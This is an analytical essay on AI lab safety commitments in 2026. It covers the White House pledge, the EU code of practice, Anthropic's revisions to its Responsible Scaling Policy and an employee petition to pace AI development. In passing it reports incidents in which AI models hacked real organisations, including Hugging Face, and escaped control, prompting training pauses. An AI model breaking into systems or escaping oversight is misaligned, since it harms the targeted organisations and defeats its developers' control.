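Anthropic signed a private promise in September, although it had argued in June that such promises were no longer enough. Its signature let others present the matter as settled. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks declared the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump. With the industry's most vocal advocate of regulation among the signers, an official could more easily tell Congress that no law was needed.

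Anthropic also had strong reasons to sign regardless of what was in the text. Four days earlier, a federal appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's decision to treat it as a supply-chain risk, and the company was preparing to sell shares. Being the only frontier lab missing from a photograph with the president would have been very damaging. In the threshold model, the penalty *P* was unusually high, so Anthropic's signature is weak evidence that it liked the text.

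The opposite reading is that no stronger alternative was available. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, Trump opposed federal legislation, Congress was deadlocked, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had described Anthropic's ideas as going far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Refusing to sign would not have created an FAA-style regulator for AI. Anthropic did sign, and helped secure a promise of outside audits from competitors including Meta and SpaceXAI. California's legislators had dropped such audits from SB 53 a year earlier.

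It is uncertain how much the promise added. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing a body that would test models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traced those talks to an essay that Demis Hassabis published in July. Outside testing was probably coming for these three anyway. Any gain lies with Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, which were not part of the plan.

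Amodei's words on the day were mild. Duball quoted him as saying that AI had "very real risks" and that ways to address them were "still under discussion", and Basu reported that he stressed to journalists that the agreement was only "a start". Duball quoted Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, using almost the same phrase at the briefing, so the phrase did little to distinguish Anthropic's position. Repeating the call for mandatory testing would have distinguished it far more, because most of the other signers would not have wanted to say the same.

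Anthropic's later conduct is mixed evidence. The draft federal bill that leaked in October shows that the company still wanted a law. But the core of the June proposal was the power to block a release, and critics said the draft would make blocking very hard. If they were right, Anthropic had softened its position on the point where the Joint Commitment was weakest.

The timing fits the view that signing diluted Anthropic's position, but export controls are another good explanation. Two days after Amodei's June essay, the Commerce Department used them against Anthropic's two best models. After having its products taken offline, Anthropic might reasonably want tighter limits on who can do that and why, whether or not it later signed a pledge. Amodei had asked for protections against arbitrary decisions even before the order. The leaked document was also only a draft, and Anthropic may have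 written much of it before the roundtable.

The pledge probably made Anthropic's position somewhat less clear but did little other harm. It did not require the company to drop a safeguard or a policy demand, and binding tests were already unlikely before anyone signed. The risk is that the audits turn out to be superficial over the next year or two. Anthropic's name would then help them look serious, and the company would have to choose between criticising its fellow signers and defending a scheme it knows is inadequate.

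Supporters of self-regulation are more hopeful. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the framework a positive step in many ways but noted that it left other questions open. The older studies suggest watching for outside pressure. The White House task force has a 120-day term and has commissioned a report on AI risk (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). If officials use that report to prepare rules, signers will have a reason to take the audits seriously. If the task force ends in February before officials use the report this way, the pledge will look more like the Climate Challenge.

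Courts may apply some pressure in the meantime. Duball reported that OpenAI already faces a class action over its models' attack on Hugging Face. An auditor's written warning that a company ignored could be damaging evidence in such a case, so a voluntary audit may have legal consequences that the signers did not agree to.

### Meta, xAI and the European code

Companies also refuse safety commitments because they find them too demanding. On 10 July 2025, the European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code.

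Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote on 18 July that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act, the law it was meant to help companies follow. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called the copyright provisions an overreach and thought other parts would harm innovation.

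The code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, which binds companies whether or not they sign. As with the EU's technical standards, a company that stays out has to prove compliance by other means, and it can expect more questions from the European Commission. The code therefore has legal backing that the Joint Commitment lacks. Companies have a reason to sign, and a careful signer knows that the holdouts must meet the same law.

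By refusing to sign the code, Meta risked little beyond bad press and extra paperwork for the first year, because the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. Other companies were resisting EU rules too. More than 40 European firms, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked the EU that month to delay parts of the AI Act, although Mistral later signed the code. The US government also disliked European technology rules, so the refusal may even have helped Meta at home.

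The potential cost is now much larger, because fines for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue. For Meta, that would have been nearly $5 billion on its 2024 figures. A signer that broke the same rules could also be fined up to 3%, though the Commission has said it may take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

xAI's partial signature seems to have bought it little goodwill. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into sexualised images that its Grok chatbot had produced of real people. That case arose under a different law, the Digital Services Act, and concerned what Grok did rather than which chapters xAI had signed.

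Neither company became an outcast among its peers. Meta remained in the Frontier Model Forum, and both were at the White House meeting in September 2026. No one accused Meta of a hidden plan to capture regulators when it declined the code, because its stated reason and its commercial interest both favored fewer rules. Anthropic drew that accusation when it declined the open-weights letter, even though the letter had no legal force and committed its signers to nothing. The difference is probably due partly to Meta having refused a European regulator that many American executives and officials already disliked, while Anthropic had refused those executives.

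## Whether labs' own safety policies have weakened under pressure

A lab writes its own safety framework alone, whereas a joint pledge contains only what several companies could all accept. If the lab keeps its old versions online, outsiders can see which promises it withdrew and when. Anthropic has the longest such record, starting with the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) it published in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, counted 11 other companies that had since adopted similar frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the RSP's best-known promise, to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models.

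### The pause pledge of 2023

The first RSP consisted mainly of if-then rules. It defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of model weights required for models with more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could train a model at the next level before it could meet that level's requirements (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

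Anthropic hoped the rule would make its staff build safeguards in time, since launches depended on them. It also hoped that rivals would copy the policy and that reaching a threshold would produce evidence to persuade governments, as Anthropic (2026) explained. It detailed the safeguards for ASL-2 and ASL-3 but left those for ASL-4 and above largely undefined, expecting to fill them in later.

The pledge had an exception from the start. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor coming close to causing a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. This was a very narrow competitor clause, a passage that makes a lab's safeguards depend on what rivals do.

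### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

Version 2.0, released in October 2024, widened that exception considerably by no longer requiring the rival to be a bad actor. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if any other frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

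Anthropic also gave itself more time and discretion. It allowed six months of improvements to a model between full evaluations instead of three, and replaced some numerical testing rules with general ones. It stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards. It removed a promise to protect its less capable models against distillation, which Amodei would ask the government to deter in 2026. But it added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and new reports on capabilities and safeguards.

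The changelog in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives technical reasons for these changes, none of which mentions rivals. For example, it says the three-month schedule had forced teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

Anthropic made two smaller revisions in 2025. In March it added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, and dropped a promise to have the tests for the next safety level ready by the time it built models at the current one. In May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could do this and that misuse by ordinary users was the greater danger.

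That argument may be right, but Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month that it first used ASL-3 safeguards, just as it had to meet that standard. Mowshowitz's complaint that requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient" fits this revision well, though the inconvenience seems to have come from the difficulty of the work rather than from outside pressure.

### What version 3.0 removed and added

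Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened by describing the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced the whole text, has no such commitment.

Instead, Anthropic separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the industry recommendations. The gap between the two lists grows as models become more dangerous:

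- For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections or better. It expects these to meet its recommendation for the industry.
- For models that could help expert teams create weapons worse than any past pandemic, it promises to extend the same protections to more kinds of request and to advise policymakers. It recommends much stronger security for the industry, roughly level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which is meant to stop theft by states.
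- For models that could dramatically speed up AI research, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that neither states nor its own chief executive could misuse the model catastrophically. Its own plan is to run ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, test its models' alignment and publish the findings.

At the top level, Anthropic thinks a developer should show that its model is safe, but promises only to work on the problem and report on its progress. The previous version of the policy would have required Anthropic to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels, and to do so earlier, when a model could do the job of an entry-level researcher. Williams and Freund also noted that Anthropic had dropped radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without explanation.

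Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, so the weakening concerns future models. It also added some duties. It now has a public Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals with target dates, and it grades its own progress on them. Every three to six months, it must produce a Risk Report that assesses overall risk and explains why the company went ahead. These reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, which matters because a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it.

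These additions have had some effect. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological safeguards in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, devotes a long chapter to misaligned models in high-stakes settings. But missing a goal has no automatic consequence, and Anthropic can conclude in a report that risk is high without stopping anything. Version 3.0 required outside review only when a report covered a "highly capable" model and was heavily redacted, and Anthropic's own officers and trustees judged whether it met those conditions.

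### The appendix on competitors

The promises to delay that remain are in an appendix, which describes three scenarios:

1. Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that nobody else will do so soon. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
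2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
3. A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

None of these covers the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for rewriting the policy, in which a careless rival is close behind. The appendix requires no delay in that situation, and the first promise lapses as soon as such a rival catches up. Anthropic is therefore most likely to pause when it has the least to lose by pausing. That makes sense if pausing alone in a close race is useless, but otherwise it favors Anthropic's own interests.

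Anthropic also needs "clear" or "strong" evidence about other companies' secret models before it has to delay, and it admits that it will often lack the information. A lab worried mainly about its own model might instead have committed to delay unless it had strong evidence that a careless competitor was about to overtake it.

### Changes since February

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, and its policy page still listed version 3.4 as current when updated on 2 December 2026. Some changes strengthened the policy. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Other changes reduced openness inside the company. Since July, the policy has required Anthropic to show fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees rather than all regular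 staff.

The April changes also slightly offset the loss of the pause pledge. The appendix to version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases outside the three scenarios, which is much weaker than a promise to pause. Anthropic described this as mostly a clarification.

The definition of "highly capable" may matter more, because the first two scenarios depend on it. In February, a model counted if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Version 3.4 requires either that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that overall AI progress has doubled or soon will, plausibly because of automation.

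Anthropic explained that the second test would not count an acceleration that other factors cancelled out. Suppose AI normally improves ninefold a year. If a chip shortage would have halved that pace, to threefold a year, but AI systems doing research doubled it back to ninefold, the test would not be met. Progress would have to reach 81-fold a year to meet it. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend is not a runaway one. But in this example AI would already be doing as much to advance AI as all other causes together, and the company would not have to make any of the delays in the first two scenarios unless its models could also replace its research staff.

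According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), Anthropic had already warned investors that it might soon reach this threshold, and the Financial Times reported in November that the company had activated part of the RSP. The exact wording could therefore soon have practical consequences.

### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, since RAND described its highest security level as "currently not possible".

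The argument for dropping the pause pledge is that the danger to the public depends on every developer's models, which makes pausing a collective-action problem. On this view, if one careful lab stops while the others continue, the labs with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful lab loses the advanced models and influence it needs to make AI safer. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that competition had made the old commitment untenable, according to the newsletter Memorandum.

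Suppose a careful lab and a careless one are equally likely to be first to build a dangerous model. If the chance of catastrophe is 4% when the careful lab is first and 10% when the careless one is, the overall risk is 7%. If the careful lab pauses, the careless one is certain to be first, and the risk rises to 10%.

The answer depends on two assumptions. The first is that the careful lab stays careful. If it takes less care in order to keep up, and its own risk rises from 4% to 8%, the overall risk is 9% and its presence in the race hardly helps. The second is that its rival is equally reckless with or without competition. If the rival slowed down without competition, and its risk fell from 10% to 6%, a pause would be safer than racing.

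Amodei (2026) accepts part of the second point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that his strategy of pulling other companies towards better practices works best when his own company is ahead, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that a lab can also set an example from second place, and that the trade is a bad one if even the best company's precautions are inadequate.

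### Objections to the rewrite

Anthropic's argument justifies an exception for careless rivals, but since 2024 its policy had already let it lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without them. Version 3.0 reversed the default. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if others were lax. Now, according to Williams and Freund, it starts from a lower level and adopts stronger measures only if others do or if it has a clear lead. It may therefore be the first to cross a threshold without the safeguards it recommends. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

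An exception that a lab expects to use gives it a motive to misjudge the evidence. Under the old rules, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to admit it. Invoking the exception would have required it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small, whether or not that was true. Williams and Freund initially reacted negatively, but concluded that open conditions were better than a pledge the company would not keep.

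Another objection is that a pause would be a visible sacrifice, so officials might believe the warning behind it and regulate every lab. Williams and Freund doubted that a Risk Report admitting unacceptable danger would attract the same attention if Anthropic released the model anyway. How officials would react to a pause is a guess, since no frontier lab has paused for long enough to find out. In the example above, if binding rules would cut the careless lab's risk to 2%, pausing would be the safer choice as long as it had more than a 37.5% chance of producing them.

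Conditional promises can also fail even when every company wants to slow down. In Granovetter's terms, if each of five labs will pause only after the other four do, none will pause. The 2023 pledge was valuable partly because it did not depend on anyone else going first. The labs could still agree to stop simultaneously, but each would need a way to check that the others had complied. Anthropic proposes such checks, and its policy recommends that third parties judge every frontier developer's safety arguments.

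Weak security also undermines the argument. Mowshowitz understood Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, to believe that Anthropic should not slow down just because it could not prevent the theft of its weights, even for models that dramatically accelerate AI research. But if a reckless government can steal the careful lab's best model, it shares the lab's lead, and staying in front helps much less than the example suggests.

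Many critics were angrier about the broken promise than about the new policy. Oliver Habryka, one of the critics Mowshowitz quotes, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. In an earlier exchange, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had dismissed doubts about the pause conditions, saying the conditions were "very clear". Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. He still wants the company held to account, because the pledge was part of why people had tolerated its work and joined it.

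This criticism seems fair. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the RSP, but it let people believe the commitment was much firmer than that. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, admitted that the company had misjudged what the policy and coordination environment would be by 2026. This will also hurt other labs, because officials and competitors now have a good reason to discount the next voluntary promise of this kind.

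Rivals might also treat the rewrite as permission to weaken their own frameworks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first RSP, so Anthropic's example had some influence. Williams and Freund feared that others would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

### The day of the Pentagon ultimatum

Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on the day Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Despite the timing, the policy's contents don't support the suspicion that Anthropic weakened it to please the government. The limits in dispute were terms of use, which the RSP did not govern, and Amodei kept them. The new policy removed the pause pledge, but Hegseth had not asked for that.

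Anthropic had also started work before the meeting. Its roadmap archive shows that it had set at least one of the new goals by 19 February, five days earlier, and the new framework, roadmap and first Risk Report would have taken more than an afternoon to write.

The timing doesn't rule out a broader political influence. The Pentagon had been pressing Anthropic since the autumn, and the company listed an "anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons for the change. The federal government seems to have influenced the change mainly by failing to regulate Anthropic's competitors, which did not require a threat against Anthropic.

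### The prospectus and the six-week delay

Anthropic has said repeatedly since February that it would stop only if others did too. In June it published a report on AI that builds AI, and Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* summarised Anthropic's position as pausing only if competitors at the frontier verifiably paused too. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace" at which AI capabilities improve, but he treated this mostly as something for companies and governments to arrange together.

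The prospectus followed in October. Mowshowitz read it as Anthropic telling investors that it would give outside evaluators access unilaterally, but that other steps to pace the frontier would be worthwhile only if the whole industry took them. He also understood the company to be saying that it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement. An investor could reasonably conclude that Anthropic would not give up its competitive position.

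Anthropic's legal form does not force this position on it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The directors could probably defend a costly delay, but they would find it harder to explain to investors who had bought shares expecting rapid growth.

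Anthropic then slowed down on its own. On 30 November, 11 days after its shares began trading, Amodei said it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the main aims were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

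Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. The delay is therefore evidence against the strongest version of Anthropic's argument, that a careful lab can't slow down until its competitors do. The old RSP would also have required Anthropic to have safeguards such as security and alignment ready first.

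The six-week delay is a weak test of whether Anthropic would accept a long pause, however. Amodei still calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Mowshowitz promised in April to admit he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at significant sacrifice, and six weeks may not qualify. The main difference from 2023 is that Anthropic chose this delay and would break no rule by deciding against one next time.

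### Which positions gave way

Earlier sections describe positions on which Anthropic has faced pressure besides the RSP. Comparing them with the RSP helps show which kind of pressure has changed its behaviour.

| Position | Main pressure against it | What Anthropic did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause if safeguards lag behind models | Competition | Replaced the pledge with plans, reports and conditional promises | Dropped |
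| Limits on military use of Claude | State threats | Gave up most limits but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons | Two limits held, the others dropped |
| Export controls on chips | Peers, including Nvidia and ITI | Left ITI and kept supporting the controls | Held |
| Strong state regulation | Peers, federal officials and its own interest in uniform rules | Endorsed SB 53, drafted a federal bill overriding many state laws, then argued for leaving states free to go further | Softened, then largely restored |
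| Mandatory tests for capable open-weight models, without a ban | Peers | Declined the July letter and repeated its own proposal | Held |

Of the pressures in the table, peer pressure has the weakest record of changing a lab's position. Other companies pressed Anthropic hardest over chips and open weights, and it changed its position on neither. But both positions could also hamper its competitors, so keeping them shows that Anthropic can tolerate its peers' disapproval, but not that it would do so against its own commercial interest.

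Keeping the two military limits is better evidence of conviction, since Anthropic lost a contract over them and put far more revenue at risk. State pressure still had some effect. Anthropic began with many limits and ended with two, which is a concession even if it kept the ones it cared about most.

The pause pledge was the only position Anthropic dropped outright, and the only one that could have stopped it from training or selling new models. Competition explains this better than disapproval does. No joint letter asked Anthropic to give up the pledge, and its peers could put pressure on it just by continuing to build models without a similar promise.

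Some of the rewrite was probably honest revision. One way to tell is to ask whether a change would still have made sense if every rival had been equally careful. Replacing fixed thresholds with broader safety arguments would have, because the tests would have been just as ambiguous. Dropping the pause pledge would not, because Anthropic's case for dropping it depends on rivals continuing while it paused. Narrowing the insider-theft standard in 2025 would have made sense if the technical reasoning was sound, though a lab under no commercial pressure might have waited until it could meet the original standard.

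Anthropic's apparent shift on state regulation is the hardest to explain. Commercial interest and state pressure could both explain the uniform national rules in its leaked October draft. By the end of November, Amodei wanted any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and opposed weakening companies' liability for harm. Criticism from safety advocates may have changed his mind, or the draft may never have been settled policy. Political advantage is another possibility. Lotz noted that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new AI restrictions were growing, so strong regulation had become safer for a company to support.

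## When a dissenting lab moves the rest of the industry

A dissenting lab can also influence its peers. Seven weeks after the open-weights letter was published without Anthropic's name, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Dario Amodei that AI development should slow down. It is unclear whether Amodei persuaded them, because AI models had broken into other companies' systems that summer, and those incidents may have changed their minds.

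### Moscovici's colour experiments

Asch had studied how a majority sways one person. In *Influence of a Consistent Minority on the Responses of a Majority in a Color Perception Task* (1969), the psychologist Serge Moscovici and two colleagues tested whether a minority could sway a majority. They put four real subjects in a room with two confederates and tested everyone's colour vision, so that nobody could blame a strange answer on colour blindness. Then they showed the group 36 blue slides of varying brightness, and each person named the colour aloud.

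When both confederates said "green" every time, the subjects said green in 8.42% of their answers, an average of about three slides each, and 32% of them said it at least once. When the confederates said green for only 24 of the 36 slides, the subjects said it in 1.25% of their answers, compared with 0.25% in a control group without confederates. Moscovici concluded that a minority gains influence by sticking to its position, because other people start to wonder whether it can see something they can't.

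Some subjects later sorted discs with colours between blue and green. Those who had sat with the consistent minority called more discs green than the control group, and the effect was, if anything, stronger among people who had never said "green" aloud. A minority may therefore change people's private judgments before they openly agree with it.

These results apply only loosely to AI labs. Nobody had money at stake, and the confederates were wrong, so such influence is no sign that a dissenter is right. The confederates also worked in pairs. When Moscovici and Lage tested a single consistent dissenter in 1976, only about 1% of answers went the dissenter's way, compared with about 10% for a pair. That is discouraging for a lab with no allies, but a lab may have some on its rivals' staff.

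Consistency is also harder for a company, which takes many positions at once. Anthropic kept asking for binding rules through 2026 but dropped its own pause pledge in February. A sceptic could cite either action as the company's real record.

### Employees who sided with a rival

The first sign of such allies came during the Pentagon dispute. In the last week of February, Google and OpenAI employees published a letter asking their executives to "stand together" in refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. On 27 February, a second coalition, including the Alphabet Workers Union and Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, urged Google, Amazon and Microsoft to reject the Pentagon's terms too, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). It also wanted the companies to disclose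 their contracts with immigration agencies, a demand unrelated to Anthropic.

The letters failed in their main aim, since OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the second. The letter from OpenAI's employees may have made the company's assurances about surveillance and the use of force more important, but OpenAI had other reasons to offer those assurances.

Workers had more success in 2018, when thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, but it could drop Maven without much risk to the rest of its business. In February 2026 the government was threatening to cut a company off from military suppliers, and any lab that refused could expect a competitor to take the work.

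### Pacing the Frontier

The employees' next letter was far more successful, partly because they asked less of their employers. In *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July, the signers wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

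The AI workers were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" but that they wanted to have the option (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The number of signatures grew for about a week:

- akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the public list, recorded 1,134 on the evening of 28 July. Of these, 267 were anonymous.
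- Mowshowitz gave 1,224 the next day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.
- Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) gave 1,273 on 30 July.
- Willison gave 1,324 on 2 August.

Anthropic supplied 533 of the first 1,134 names, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Slightly more than half of the signers worked for companies other than Anthropic, though SpaceXAI was conspicuously missing. A count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, which Mowshowitz quotes, put the share of employees who had signed by that evening at 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. These shares are small, but the signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

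Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition. OpenAI's endorsement applied to a future point when it believed that progress "may be so high" that the world would need to pace it. Sam Altman went a little further on 29 July, telling reporters that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI was therefore partly responsible for the position rather than simply won over to it.

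The wording made it easy to join. In the threshold model, an organiser can win over reluctant signers by making it worse not to sign, which is roughly what happened with the open-weights letter that same week, or by removing whatever they object to. Here the drafters took the second approach. They wrote "pace" instead of "pause" and avoided describing the worst outcomes, and anyone afraid of an employer's reaction could sign anonymously. Nate Soares complained that the result was "softpedaling", pointing out that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security breaches or the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous but thought this was the right tradeoff, since a blunter text would have had fewer and less senior signers.

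Axios noted that Anthropic stood alone on open weights even as rival labs increasingly shared its main worry, that AI was advancing faster than anyone could safely control.

### The September calls for a slowdown

By September, others were asking the labs to do more than prepare. On 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged them to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing development, in a letter hosted by the New York State Assembly (2026). Within days, Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July petition, resigned from Anthropic with a warning about the threat AI posed to humanity.

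Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) summarises Amodei's three proposed steps. First, AI companies would bring in outside evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

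Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. It promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, ABC News reported. The second step needed the government's help, because competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law. Amodei suggested a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations.

For the third step, he ranked possible agreements by difficulty. A ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He argued that slowing self-improvement from extremely fast to somewhat fast would give up little strategic advantage, much as Cold War treaties capped missile numbers but left each side with a deterrent.

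Altman called the plan for evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. He welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but did not think the labs needed to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also expressed agreement that day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Musk mainly supported a slowdown and did not offer a detailed plan of his own.

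Trump rejected the calls. He described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy" and questioned why executives would want regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Others suspected that the executives were serving their own interests. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, though he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who has often criticised technology companies, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

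The opposition came from the left as well as the right. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the liberal *Washington Monthly*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the exemption request a ruse.

The labs did not get what Amodei had asked for. By early October, companhad approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, and the administration had dismissed the request as moat-digging, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The main joint result was the Joint Commitment of 29 September, which covers controls and audits but sets no pace. In early December there was still no public sign of a shared speed limit. Companies that slowed down did so individually, as Anthropic did with its six-week training delay in November.

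### Why the labs converged

Anthropic made its argument before the July petition appeared. Axios reported that on 4 June it became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. According to Nolan, Anthropic had also argued in its research that month that the world lacked tools to deliberately pace AI development, which is almost exactly the petition's claim. The plan for evaluators is even better evidence of influence because it was specific, Anthropic adopted it alone, and on the day it appeared Altman praised it and promised to copy it.

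But acting first doesn't prove that a lab persuaded the others. Weber's pedestrians all open their umbrellas because it is raining, so the first to do so need not have influenced the rest. Here, the shared cause was the breach of Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, a week before the petition. Altman called it the first security breach that he had felt "viscerally", and it led OpenAI to pause some of its own training. OpenAI had no agreement with Anthropic at that point. Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after another escape. Persuasion alone would not explain why OpenAI paused when it did.

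The incidents also influenced people with no stake in the labs' rivalry. When Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the petition on 4 August, he cited models from both OpenAI and Anthropic that had hacked real organisations (Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*). But the incidents can't explain everything, because Anthropic's call in June and OpenAI's proposal for mandatory federal evaluations both came before the Hugging Face disclosure. Organisers must also have begun gathering more than 1,100 signatures before 28 July, though perhaps only days before.

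Employee pressure looks weaker as an independent cause. OpenAI's leaders resisted their staff in February and agreed with them in July, so staff wishes alone can't explain the change. Many of the best-known signers in July ran research or safety at their companies, so the petition they helped write wasn't simply pressure from staff on executives. Staff may still have mattered inside Anthropic. Amodei's essay followed Coxon's resignation within days, but its plan was so detailed that work on it had probably already begun.

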